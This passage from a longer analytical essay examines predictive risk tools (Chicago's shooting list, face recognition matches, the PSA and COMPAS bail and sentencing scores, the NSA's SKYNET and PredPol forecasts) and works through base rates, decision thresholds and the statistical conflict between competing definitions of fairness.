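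In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list, after staff had reviewed the scores and made some changes. It told district commanders to act on the names but gave them almost no guidance on how. Some commanders sent officers to people's homes, and others asked officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list. At the department's performance meetings, more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations that the researchers observed did not mention the list.

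Chicago would not assign people to the list at random, so the evaluation compared people on the list with similar people who had been left off. This was possible because the two groups' scores overlapped. Some districts had few very high scorers and filled their lists with lower-scoring people, and staff left off some people with high scores. The researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the people on the list in age, arrest history and past contact with the police, then adjusted for the remaining differences in risk.

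Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than a matched comparison group. The city's homicides fell, but they had been falling before the list existed. Police recorded more street encounters with people on the list. People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group.

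The researchers thought it more plausible that the list made police more likely to suspect the people on it than that it made those people more violent. Extra street encounters did not account for the arrests, and the department said that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, police were using a tool meant for finding potential victims to find culprits. That might have helped solve some shootings, but the evaluation could not show that it prevented any.

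The list also shows that a high relative risk can still be a low absolute risk. People on it were 233 times as likely to be killed as Chicago residents without a criminal record, but only three of the 426 (0.7%) died by homicide that year, out of 405 homicides in the city. An officer who heard only the relative figure would probably overestimate how many people on the list would be killed.

Later versions were much broader. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two, which used factors such as past shooting injuries, arrests for violence or weapons, and age at the latest arrest. Both were designed to predict whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting within 18 months. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score, so 399,412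 people had one by July 2018. A person who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for victims.

The inspector found that officers often misunderstood the scores. One commander thought that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's own data confirmed only 16.3% as members. The scores also went more than two years without an update. An arrest raised a person's score even if it ended in an acquittal. All sworn officers could see the scores, and police put them in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The department used the scores to refer people to social services, but commanders could also consider them when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

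Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants. The programme somewhat resembled Lavender, though its consequences were far less severe. In both cases, some staff came to treat a list that supposedly gave them a starting point as fact about the people on it.

### From a face to an arrest

Face recognition makes no forecast. A detective has an image of an unknown person, perhaps a frame from a shop camera, and wants a name. The software:

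1. turns the face into a set of numbers, in such a way that two pictures of the same person should produce similar numbers;
2. compares them with the numbers for faces in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photos;
3. returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity.

Someone then picks a candidate from the list or rejects them all. Somebody ranks first even if the culprit is not in the database, unless the police set a minimum similarity score. A blurred image makes a wrong candidate more likely.

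Police rules commonly treat a facial recognition match as a lead. Under the Orlando police policy quoted in Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*, a match is neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest. The detective needs more evidence and often gets it by showing a witness the matched person's photo among pictures of other people.

This check is weaker than it looks because the same resemblance can produce both the software's match and the witness's identification. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the person in the image. If he is innocent, the witness sees a lookalike next to several people who resemble the culprit less, and may well pick the lookalike.

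Something like this apparently happened to a Florida man named Robert Dillon. Police were looking for a man seen in November 2023, and face recognition software matched him to Dillon. They showed two witnesses Dillon's photo among similar pictures, and both picked him, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The police arrested him, but the match was wrong. They later defended the arrest by pointing out that they had not relied on the software alone. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* covers Dillon's lawsuit.

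In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face matches. The latest count, in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, is at least 14, including a Ms. Williams, who lost her job after her arrest. The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* lists an allegation that a Kentucky detective's reliance on a false match led to the arrest of a Nebraska man, who may or may not be included in that count.

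These are only the cases that became public. A suspect who never learns that police used the software cannot complain about it, and there is no national count of searches, so we cannot use these cases to work out how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest. Most of the known victims are Black, though Dillon is white. Government tests have found that error rates differ by race for most algorithms, but only very slightly for the best ones.

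When Detroit settled a wrongful arrest lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed not to hold a photo lineup based on a facial recognition match alone. They must now first have independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

### A bail score step by step

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial risk assessment whose points system fits on a few pages. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed it. Its nine factors cover age, the current charge and the person's record. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The Utah courts' scoring guide, *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), leaves out juvenile records.

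The PSA separately predicts whether the defendant will miss a court hearing, whether police will arrest him again before trial, and whether they will arrest him for a violent offence. "Arrest" includes a citation or summons, so a defendant can count as rearrested without being jailed.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22. Police arrested him for shoplifting while he was awaiting trial on a drug charge. He has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one court date last year and has never received a jail or prison sentence. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the tool. A dash means that the factor does not count towards that prediction.

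| Daniel's record | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony or violent convictions | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearings | 0 | – | – |
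| No earlier sentence of incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The points convert unevenly into scores. For a new arrest, 5 or 6 points give a score of 4, and 7 or 8 give a score of 5. If Daniel had turned 23 the day before his arrest, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4.

The pending drug charge matters even more. It accounts for three of his seven points for a new arrest, although no court has yet decided whether he is guilty. If prosecutors had dropped it a week earlier, his score would have been 3. If Daniel had shoved a guard on his way out of the shop and the police had made the current charge a violent offence, he would have two more points in the last column. That would bring the total to 4, which is enough for a violence flag. A police officer's choice of charge could therefore determine whether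 the judge sees a flag.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives each defendant a set of scores, which are not probabilities. Before a court system adopts the PSA, it must draw up a "release conditions matrix", a local table that matches each combination of scores to conditions such as phone reminders or regular check-ins, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, applies the matrix and prepares the report. Because local officials choose the conditions, defendants with the same scores could face stricter conditions in one county than in another. Judges can depart from the matrix.

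### Scores at sentencing: COMPAS and OASys

COMPAS is older, longer and less open than the PSA. Northpointe, an American company now called Equivant, designed it mainly to help corrections staff decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Its full questionnaire has 137 items. Staff fill in some from criminal records and ask the person about others, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how many friends use illegal drugs. Only some of the answers count towards the scores for reoffending. The score for violent reoffending, for example, combines current age, age at first arrest, past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with work and education. The company has described these factors but keeps their weights secret.

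The software ranks the result against a reference group divided into tenths. A score of 8 means that the person falls in the eighth tenth, with about 70% of the group below, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Judges see COMPAS scores in the reports they read before sentencing. Wisconsin's highest court allowed this in State v. Loomis in 2016, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. That year, the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which began a long dispute about what makes a score fair.

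England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement. A probation or prison officer reviews a person's offences, housing, work, relationships, drug and alcohol use, and attitudes. Statistical formulas then estimate the chance of proven reoffending within one or two years. One formula uses mostly age, sex and criminal record, while others add circumstances that can change, such as drinking or unemployment. In a separate part, the officer judges from the evidence how much harm the person might do and to whom.

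The assessment can inform a report to a sentencing judge, a plan for someone's time in prison and a parole decision, so an error can affect a person for years. If an officer wrongly records before sentencing that a defendant has a drug problem, the entry may later put him on a course he does not need or count against him at a parole hearing. But an assessment that includes drinking and unemployment can improve when he finds a job, whereas the PSA uses only his age, charges and record.

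### The position in 2025 and 2026

Risk scoring continued in the United States after PredPol and Chicago's list closed. Courts across New Jersey and in many other places use the PSA, and Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. Federal prisons use their own score, PATTERN, to help determine whether prisoners can use credits to leave earlier.

In August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for the first stage of an interactive map of England and Wales that is supposed to predict where crime will happen, with a working system due by 2030. It would combine data from police, councils and social services, which is much more than PredPol used. Place-based prediction was already common in Britain. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used it and that 11 had used tools to predict the behaviour of individuals.

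The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether data could help identify people likely to kill. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the study, which officials had originally called the "homicide prediction project". It drew on police and probation records, and the documents listed mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability among the types of data officials expected to be useful. Statewatch said the data included people without convictions. The ministry denied this and said the project was only for research, to improve the assessment of people already on probation. It has not announced an operational tool. The problem Chicago had would be worse for any such tool, because very few people on probation go on to kill anyone.

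Since 2023 London's Metropolitan Police has ranked men reported for violence against women by the harm they are thought to have done, and has concentrated on the 100 at the top. This programme, V100, starts with reports of serious offences by the men themselves, so detectives can investigate those offences and bring charges. Chicago's first list, by contrast, included people because of who they had been arrested with.

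Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows software to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover predictions of where crime will occur or apply to police in Britain.

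## Error rates and the choice of a threshold

The simplest objection to these tools is that they make mistakes about matters of life and liberty. In steps, it runs:

1. The tools err.
2. Their errors fall on innocent people.
3. The harm is grave and often irreversible.
4. Therefore officials should not let the tools guide decisions about force, liberty or punishment.

Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that even if outsiders could confirm a low margin of error, a tool that proposes targets at an unprecedented rate would still put thousands of civilian lives at risk. Nobody seriously disputes that the tools make errors, but it is much harder to find out how often, partly because the published figures measure different things.

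### What "90% accurate" can mean

Suppose that software screens a district of 1,000,000 people, 3% of whom are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. These figures are invented, but they would make the software seem accurate.

- Of the 30,000 fighters, the software flags 27,000 and misses 3,000.
- Of the 970,000 civilians, it flags 48,500.
- The list therefore has 75,500 names, of which 27,000 are right. The positive predictive value is about 36%.

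Almost two out of three people on the list are civilians. The district has about 32 civilians for every fighter, so 5% of the civilians outnumber 90% of the fighters. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fighters that the tool flags and *f* the share of civilians that it flags:

positive predictive value = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For nine out of ten names to be right in this district, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of civilians, not 5%.

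If a list of 37,000 names, the reported length of Lavender's list, is 90% correct, about 3,700 of the names are wrong. A list of the same length with a positive predictive value of 36% would contain almost 24,000 civilians. An army could truthfully call the tool behind either list "90% accurate", because the first is right about 90% of the names and the second finds 90% of the fighters. If accuracy means the share of all people sorted correctly, the district's software scores 95%.

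The sample check that officers described for Lavender seems to have measured the share of names that were correct, which is the useful figure. But that figure holds only for the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. If commanders later lower the threshold to get more names, that share will normally fall.

The confidence a tool reports can also differ from its accuracy. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to Military Times. The program had performed well under ideal conditions, but a subtle change ruined its performance, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The general blamed the training data.

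### SKYNET

The best-known real case of the base-rate problem in war is SKYNET, a program of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. It searched phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. NSA staff presented the program in June 2012, in slides that Edward Snowden later leaked (NSA's *SKYNET*, 2012).

The staff started with seven known couriers. They scanned about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, and for each phone they calculated 80 features of its owner's travel and calls. To test the method, they hid one courier at a time, trained the software to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They used 100,000 random phones to represent ordinary Pakistanis. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged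 0.18% of the random phones. After the staff added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

Among 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag 99,000, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 real couriers, the version with the lower rate would have flagged 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about 1% of its flags would have been right.

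In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. American drone strikes had killed an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. The government had classified most of them as extremists, but they may have been innocent, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, a summary of the article. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who works on human rights abuses, told the magazine that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it had trained and tested the software on the same records, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports. The slides describe holding out each courier in turn, which answers part of this, but they do not make clear whether the staff also kept separate sets of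 ordinary phones for training and testing. Ball's other complaint, that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, is harder to answer, because there were only seven couriers and "half" of them means three or four people.

Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian, questioning whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose whom to kill, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. The Just Security article also says phone data were much more likely to be one of several sources that analysts and commanders consulted.

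Robbins seems to be right about the deaths. Nothing in the slides connects a flag to a strike, and the program's results were still "preliminary" in June 2012, so it can hardly explain the strikes of the previous eight years. The figure of 99,000 also depends on the NSA acting on every phone above the threshold, but the slides cover only the 100 and 500 phones with the highest scores.

Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, the NSA was already monitoring 21, which the presenters took as a sign that they were "on the right track". A random choice would have produced fewer than one, so the software did far better than chance. But the staff could not tell from the scores whether the other 479 owners were undiscovered couriers or ordinary travellers. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in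 Islamabad. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reports that Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and a reporter who does that may well travel like a courier.

### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

Crime forecasts are easier to check because police keep records of reported crimes. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the technology news organisation The Markup, examines forecasts that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. It compares them with crimes reported between late February and mid-December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime, a box about 150 metres across and a police shift of more than 11 hours.

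| Type of crime | Forecasts | Share that matched a reported crime | Reported crimes | Crimes that a forecast matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All types that the software forecast | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

Geolitica's hit rate of under 0.5%, which made the headlines, was bound to be low because the software issued 80 forecasts a day for a city with about one such crime a day. Even if a forecast had matched every one of the 336 crimes, only about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right, or slightly more if some overlapped. It is more telling that the software anticipated only a tenth of the crimes (last column), even with 80 attempts a day.

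Plainfield was a good place for a test because its police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. Where police do act on forecasts, a correct one might look wrong because patrols deterred the crime. The test's main weakness is that victims do not report every crime. A federal survey found that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). If the software had predicted unreported crimes equally well, its true hit rate would have been around 1%.

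Results from one small city cannot be generalized to all of Geolitica's customers. The company had warned the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime, where the base rate is low. A newer audit of the same product is unlikely because Geolitica closed a few months after The Markup published its results.

Most of the wrong forecasts would have taken up 20 minutes of an officer's time, a far less serious harm than the grave one in the third step of the objection. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of the founders, still objected to sending police to places without crime. "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there," he told The Markup. Even so, a hit rate of 1% might be tolerable for planning a patrol route, though it would be indefensible for deciding whom to arrest.

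### What a threshold says about the two errors

The second step of the objection counts only false positives, but false negatives can also hurt innocent people. A released defendant may attack a woman, or a rocket that nobody found in time may hit a family.

A short calculation shows how a threshold weighs the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *F* the harm of acting against the wrong person and *N* the harm of leaving the right person alone. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding back has an expected harm of *pN*. Acting is the less harmful choice only if:

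*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*)

If the two errors are equally bad, any probability above 50% is enough to justify acting. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. Courts refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but such a strict standard makes sense only if convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

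Bail standards are lower because detention before trial is usually shorter than a sentence and carries no finding of guilt. Some risk labels still fall far short of them. In 2016 ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, only 20% of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to commit a violent crime were later charged with one. By the formula above, jailing everyone with that label would make sense only if releasing one violent offender were at least four times as bad as jailing one harmless person. A judge might believe that, but it should be stated explicitly so that nobody has to infer it from a software setting.

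The next table applies three thresholds to the invented district of 1,000,000 people. The first row is the earlier example.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27,000 | 3,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| Medium | 18,000 | 12,000 | 4,850 | 79% |
| High | 9,000 | 21,000 | 485 | 95% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 9,000 fighters and 4,365 civilians to the list.

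The First Additional Protocol's presumption of civilian status partly settles whether a commander may accept that exchange. At the low threshold, a person on the list is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so the presumption would clearly rule out an attack based on the flag alone. It is much less clear whether the remaining 5% at the high threshold counts as "doubt". Britain declared on joining the Protocol that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. According to Just Security, the ICRC has accepted that attackers must assess carefully whether they have "sufficient indications to warrant an attack".

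The US Law of War Manual once rejected the presumption. As quoted by Just Security, it stated that customary law contained no such rule and that a presumption might require more certainty than is possible in war. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but neither version gives a percentage for the certainty required.

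### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these calculations assume that somebody can tell a right flag from a wrong one. For many tools, this is doubtful.

Court tools mostly learn from rearrests, so a man who burgles ten houses without getting caught is counted as not reoffending, while someone arrested by mistake is counted as reoffending, even if prosecutors drop the case the next day. Police are also more likely to catch people for the same behaviour on heavily patrolled streets, which is one way errors can become unequal between groups. Using convictions instead would remove some wrongful arrests from the data, but it would miss even more crimes.

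If the police often overlook offences by one kind of person, software trained on arrests will rate such people as low risk. Next year's arrests will seem to confirm the rating, so an audit that uses the same records cannot detect the error.

Confirmed answers are even rarer in war. Just Security cites records in which American officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". An army that never identifies the dead cannot calculate how many of its flags were right. SKYNET's designers instead counted it as a good sign when the software gave high rankings to phones that the NSA was already monitoring. But monitoring shows only that somebody had suspected the owner. Zaidan, a journalist, was already on a terrorist watch list, so if the NSA was monitoring his phone, the designers would have counted the software's selection of him as a success.

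The problem is smaller for tools that predict or detect something visible. *Raven Sentry* describes an American tool that predicted where attacks would take place in Afghanistan, and such predictions can be checked against the attacks that follow. Analysts can also often confirm from a better image that an object was a tank. Membership of an armed group is much harder to verify, so accuracy figures for fighters deserve less trust than those for vehicles. Errors about membership are also the most likely to put a civilian on a target list.

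### Whether people do better

The objection is incomplete because its first three steps are also true of people. Judges and intelligence analysts err, their errors harm innocent people, and the harm can be just as grave. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. The objection's conclusion follows only if officials would make fewer or less serious errors without the tools.

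The most careful evidence against that premise concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would miss court. They could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Starting with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, they let the algorithm "jail" the riskiest until it matched a stricter judge's detention rate, then compared its results with that judge's.

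The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed appearances by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing missed appearances. These estimates assume that judges follow the algorithm, which they often do not. Judges may also care about things that the algorithm ignored, such as a defendant's children. Still, if a tool could keep thousands of people out of jail without increasing missed hearings, that is a serious problem for the argument that such tools should be banned because they harm the innocent.

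Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants from Broward County would be rearrested within two years. Participants read a short description of each defendant, with their age, sex, charge and criminal history. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, and the majority vote of a group of 20 was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

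Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment for *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But the original participants had learned after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such feedback, let alone immediately. Without this feedback, participants did worse and the algorithms' lead grew. Algorithms also outperformed people in the three other datasets the researchers tried, and when both received more detailed information about each defendant. The 2018 result therefore shows that COMPAS was no better than a very simple formula, but not that judges can do without a formula. All three studies, however, measured success by court and arrest records, so the label problem applies to people and algorithms alike.

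The evidence on military tools is much thinner. In the one published comparison, Pentagon data reported in 2024, analysts were 84% accurate and Maven about 60%. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dramatic improvement since then but gives no new accuracy figure. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which developed Maven's imagery algorithms, complains that intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than their analysts. She may be right about the double standard, but she also writes of models that outperform people at detection without giving test results.

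Analysts can look at only a fraction of the images. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. So software that is right 60% of the time may still be useful for choosing which images an analyst sees first, but not for choosing what to attack.

A tool that errs less often than people do can still harm more people if it increases the number of decisions. If analysts propose 100 targets and 10% are wrong, they make 10 mistakes, but if software helps them propose 1,000 and 5% are wrong, they make 50. This part of Viveros Álvarez's objection still holds after the comparison with human error, and the Israeli and American wars suggest that armies use faster tools to attack more targets. In bail hearings, however, judges must decide about everyone the police bring before them, with or without a score, so a lower error rate means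 fewer mistakes.

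## Unequal errors and competing definitions of fairness

A tool can make fewer mistakes than judges and still make most of them about one group. The fairness objection starts from the idea that two equally harmless people should run the same risk of the state treating them as dangerous. Critics therefore consider a tool unfair if it flags harmless Black defendants more often than harmless white ones, even if its overall error rate is low. There is good evidence of unequal errors, at least for COMPAS, but it is much harder to settle whether they amount to unfairness, partly because no realistic tool can treat two groups equally in every respect.

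### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above "low" (5 or more out of 10) as a flag. The percentages below come from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
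| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely not to have been flagged. COMPAS does not ask about race, but ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same later conduct. That comparison controls for only a few of the factors COMPAS asks about, so it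 cannot show which questions produced the gap.

Northpointe, the vendor, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Flags were right about equally often for Black and white defendants, and defendants with the same score had about the same rearrest rate regardless of race. A judge who sees a 7 should therefore expect the same risk of rearrest whether the defendant is Black or white. Statisticians call this property calibration, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS roughly had it.

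ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of records from its data, but mistakenly kept some who had been rearrested. This inflated the two-year rearrest rate to 45.1%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true rate at 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains. But it does mean the flags were less reliable than either side thought. If the error rates stay the same, about 52% of all flags were right, compared with 61% in the original data.

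### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that four numbers describing any yes-or-no prediction are tied together:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the tool flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the property whom it flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, and *p* is the base rate.

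The formula follows from simple counting, as an invented example shows. A group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 0.5, and the tool has a TPR of 0.7 and a PPV of 0.6. Police will rearrest 500 of the defendants, and the tool flags 350 of those. A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three right ones, so there are about 233 wrong flags. These are all among the 500 people who are not rearrested, which gives an FPR of about 0.47.

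A second group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 0.4, and the tool has the same PPV and TPR as before. It correctly flags 280 people and wrongly flags about 187 of the 600 who would not reoffend, so the FPR is 0.31. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

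If a county required an FPR of 0.31 for both groups and kept the TPR at 0.7, flags would be correct 69% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same flag differently, which Northpointe's standard is meant to prevent.

The same formula splits the gap in Broward County into three factors. The difference in base rates multiplies the FPR for Black defendants by about 1.6. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested but only 52% of the white ones, which multiplies the FPR by 1.4. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduces it by about 15%, leaving it 1.9 times the FPR for white defendants. Raising the cutoff would not have solved the problem, since Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher cutoff.

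She also showed that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between people in the two groups who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their FPRs. With ProPublica's figures, a rule that added a year in jail for each flag would give Black defendants who did not reoffend an average of 2.6 months more in jail than their white counterparts. If the flag instead led to something helpful, such as a place on a job programme, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

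Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching theorem for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% turn out to have the property, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
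- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members who have the property, and *y* the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

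Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any risk scores, including a judge's mental estimate for each defendant. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure.

### Which measure matters

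If the measures conflict, either some unfairness is unavoidable or some of them do not measure fairness. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns how to treat people. She gives the example of a doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a bat has infected a baby with rabies but still recommends the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. Like the choice of a threshold, the right action depends on how bad each error would be as well as on the probability.

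Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the *ratio* of false positives to false negatives is a warning sign that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. She does not conclude that unequal error rates are themselves unfair. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but half the false negative rate for white defendants, a very large difference by this test.

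Separating belief from action is open to objection because the decision to jail someone depends partly on how likely the flag is to be right. A flag that is right 69% of the time for one group and 60% for another could justify detention in the first group but not the second. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for decisions. Her ratio can also mislead by making it look as though Broward County cared less about false alarms when the defendant was Black. ProPublica applied the same cutoff to everyone, and the ratios differ largely because white defendants' scores were bunched at the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly.

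The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that equal error rates are not required for fairness at all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Chance also sends each person to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for any coin above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are:

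| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm seems perfectly fair, because nobody could make better predictions and it ignores the rooms. Yet it makes more errors in Room B, where the coins are harder to predict. Hedden lists eleven statistical tests of fairness that researchers have proposed, and the algorithm passes only calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. The ten tests it fails include equal positive predictive value, which was part of Northpointe's own defence.

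This is a strong argument against treating any of the ten as a definition of fairness, but it has less bearing on COMPAS. As Hedden acknowledges, nobody has oppressed people for being in Room A, and room membership does not affect how a coin lands, while race can affect a person's record and circumstances. He also thinks that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk, unlike his two rooms. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the tests are not necessary for every system, but argues that his example does not apply to most systems in use today and that some of the tests may be necessary for those systems.

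Calibration is not enough for fairness either. Suppose a county scored white defendants individually but gave every Black defendant the same score of 51%, the group's rearrest rate. The scores would be calibrated within both groups, but a clean record would not lower a Black defendant's score. Hedden's view is consistent with this, since he thinks fairness may also restrict which facts a tool uses.

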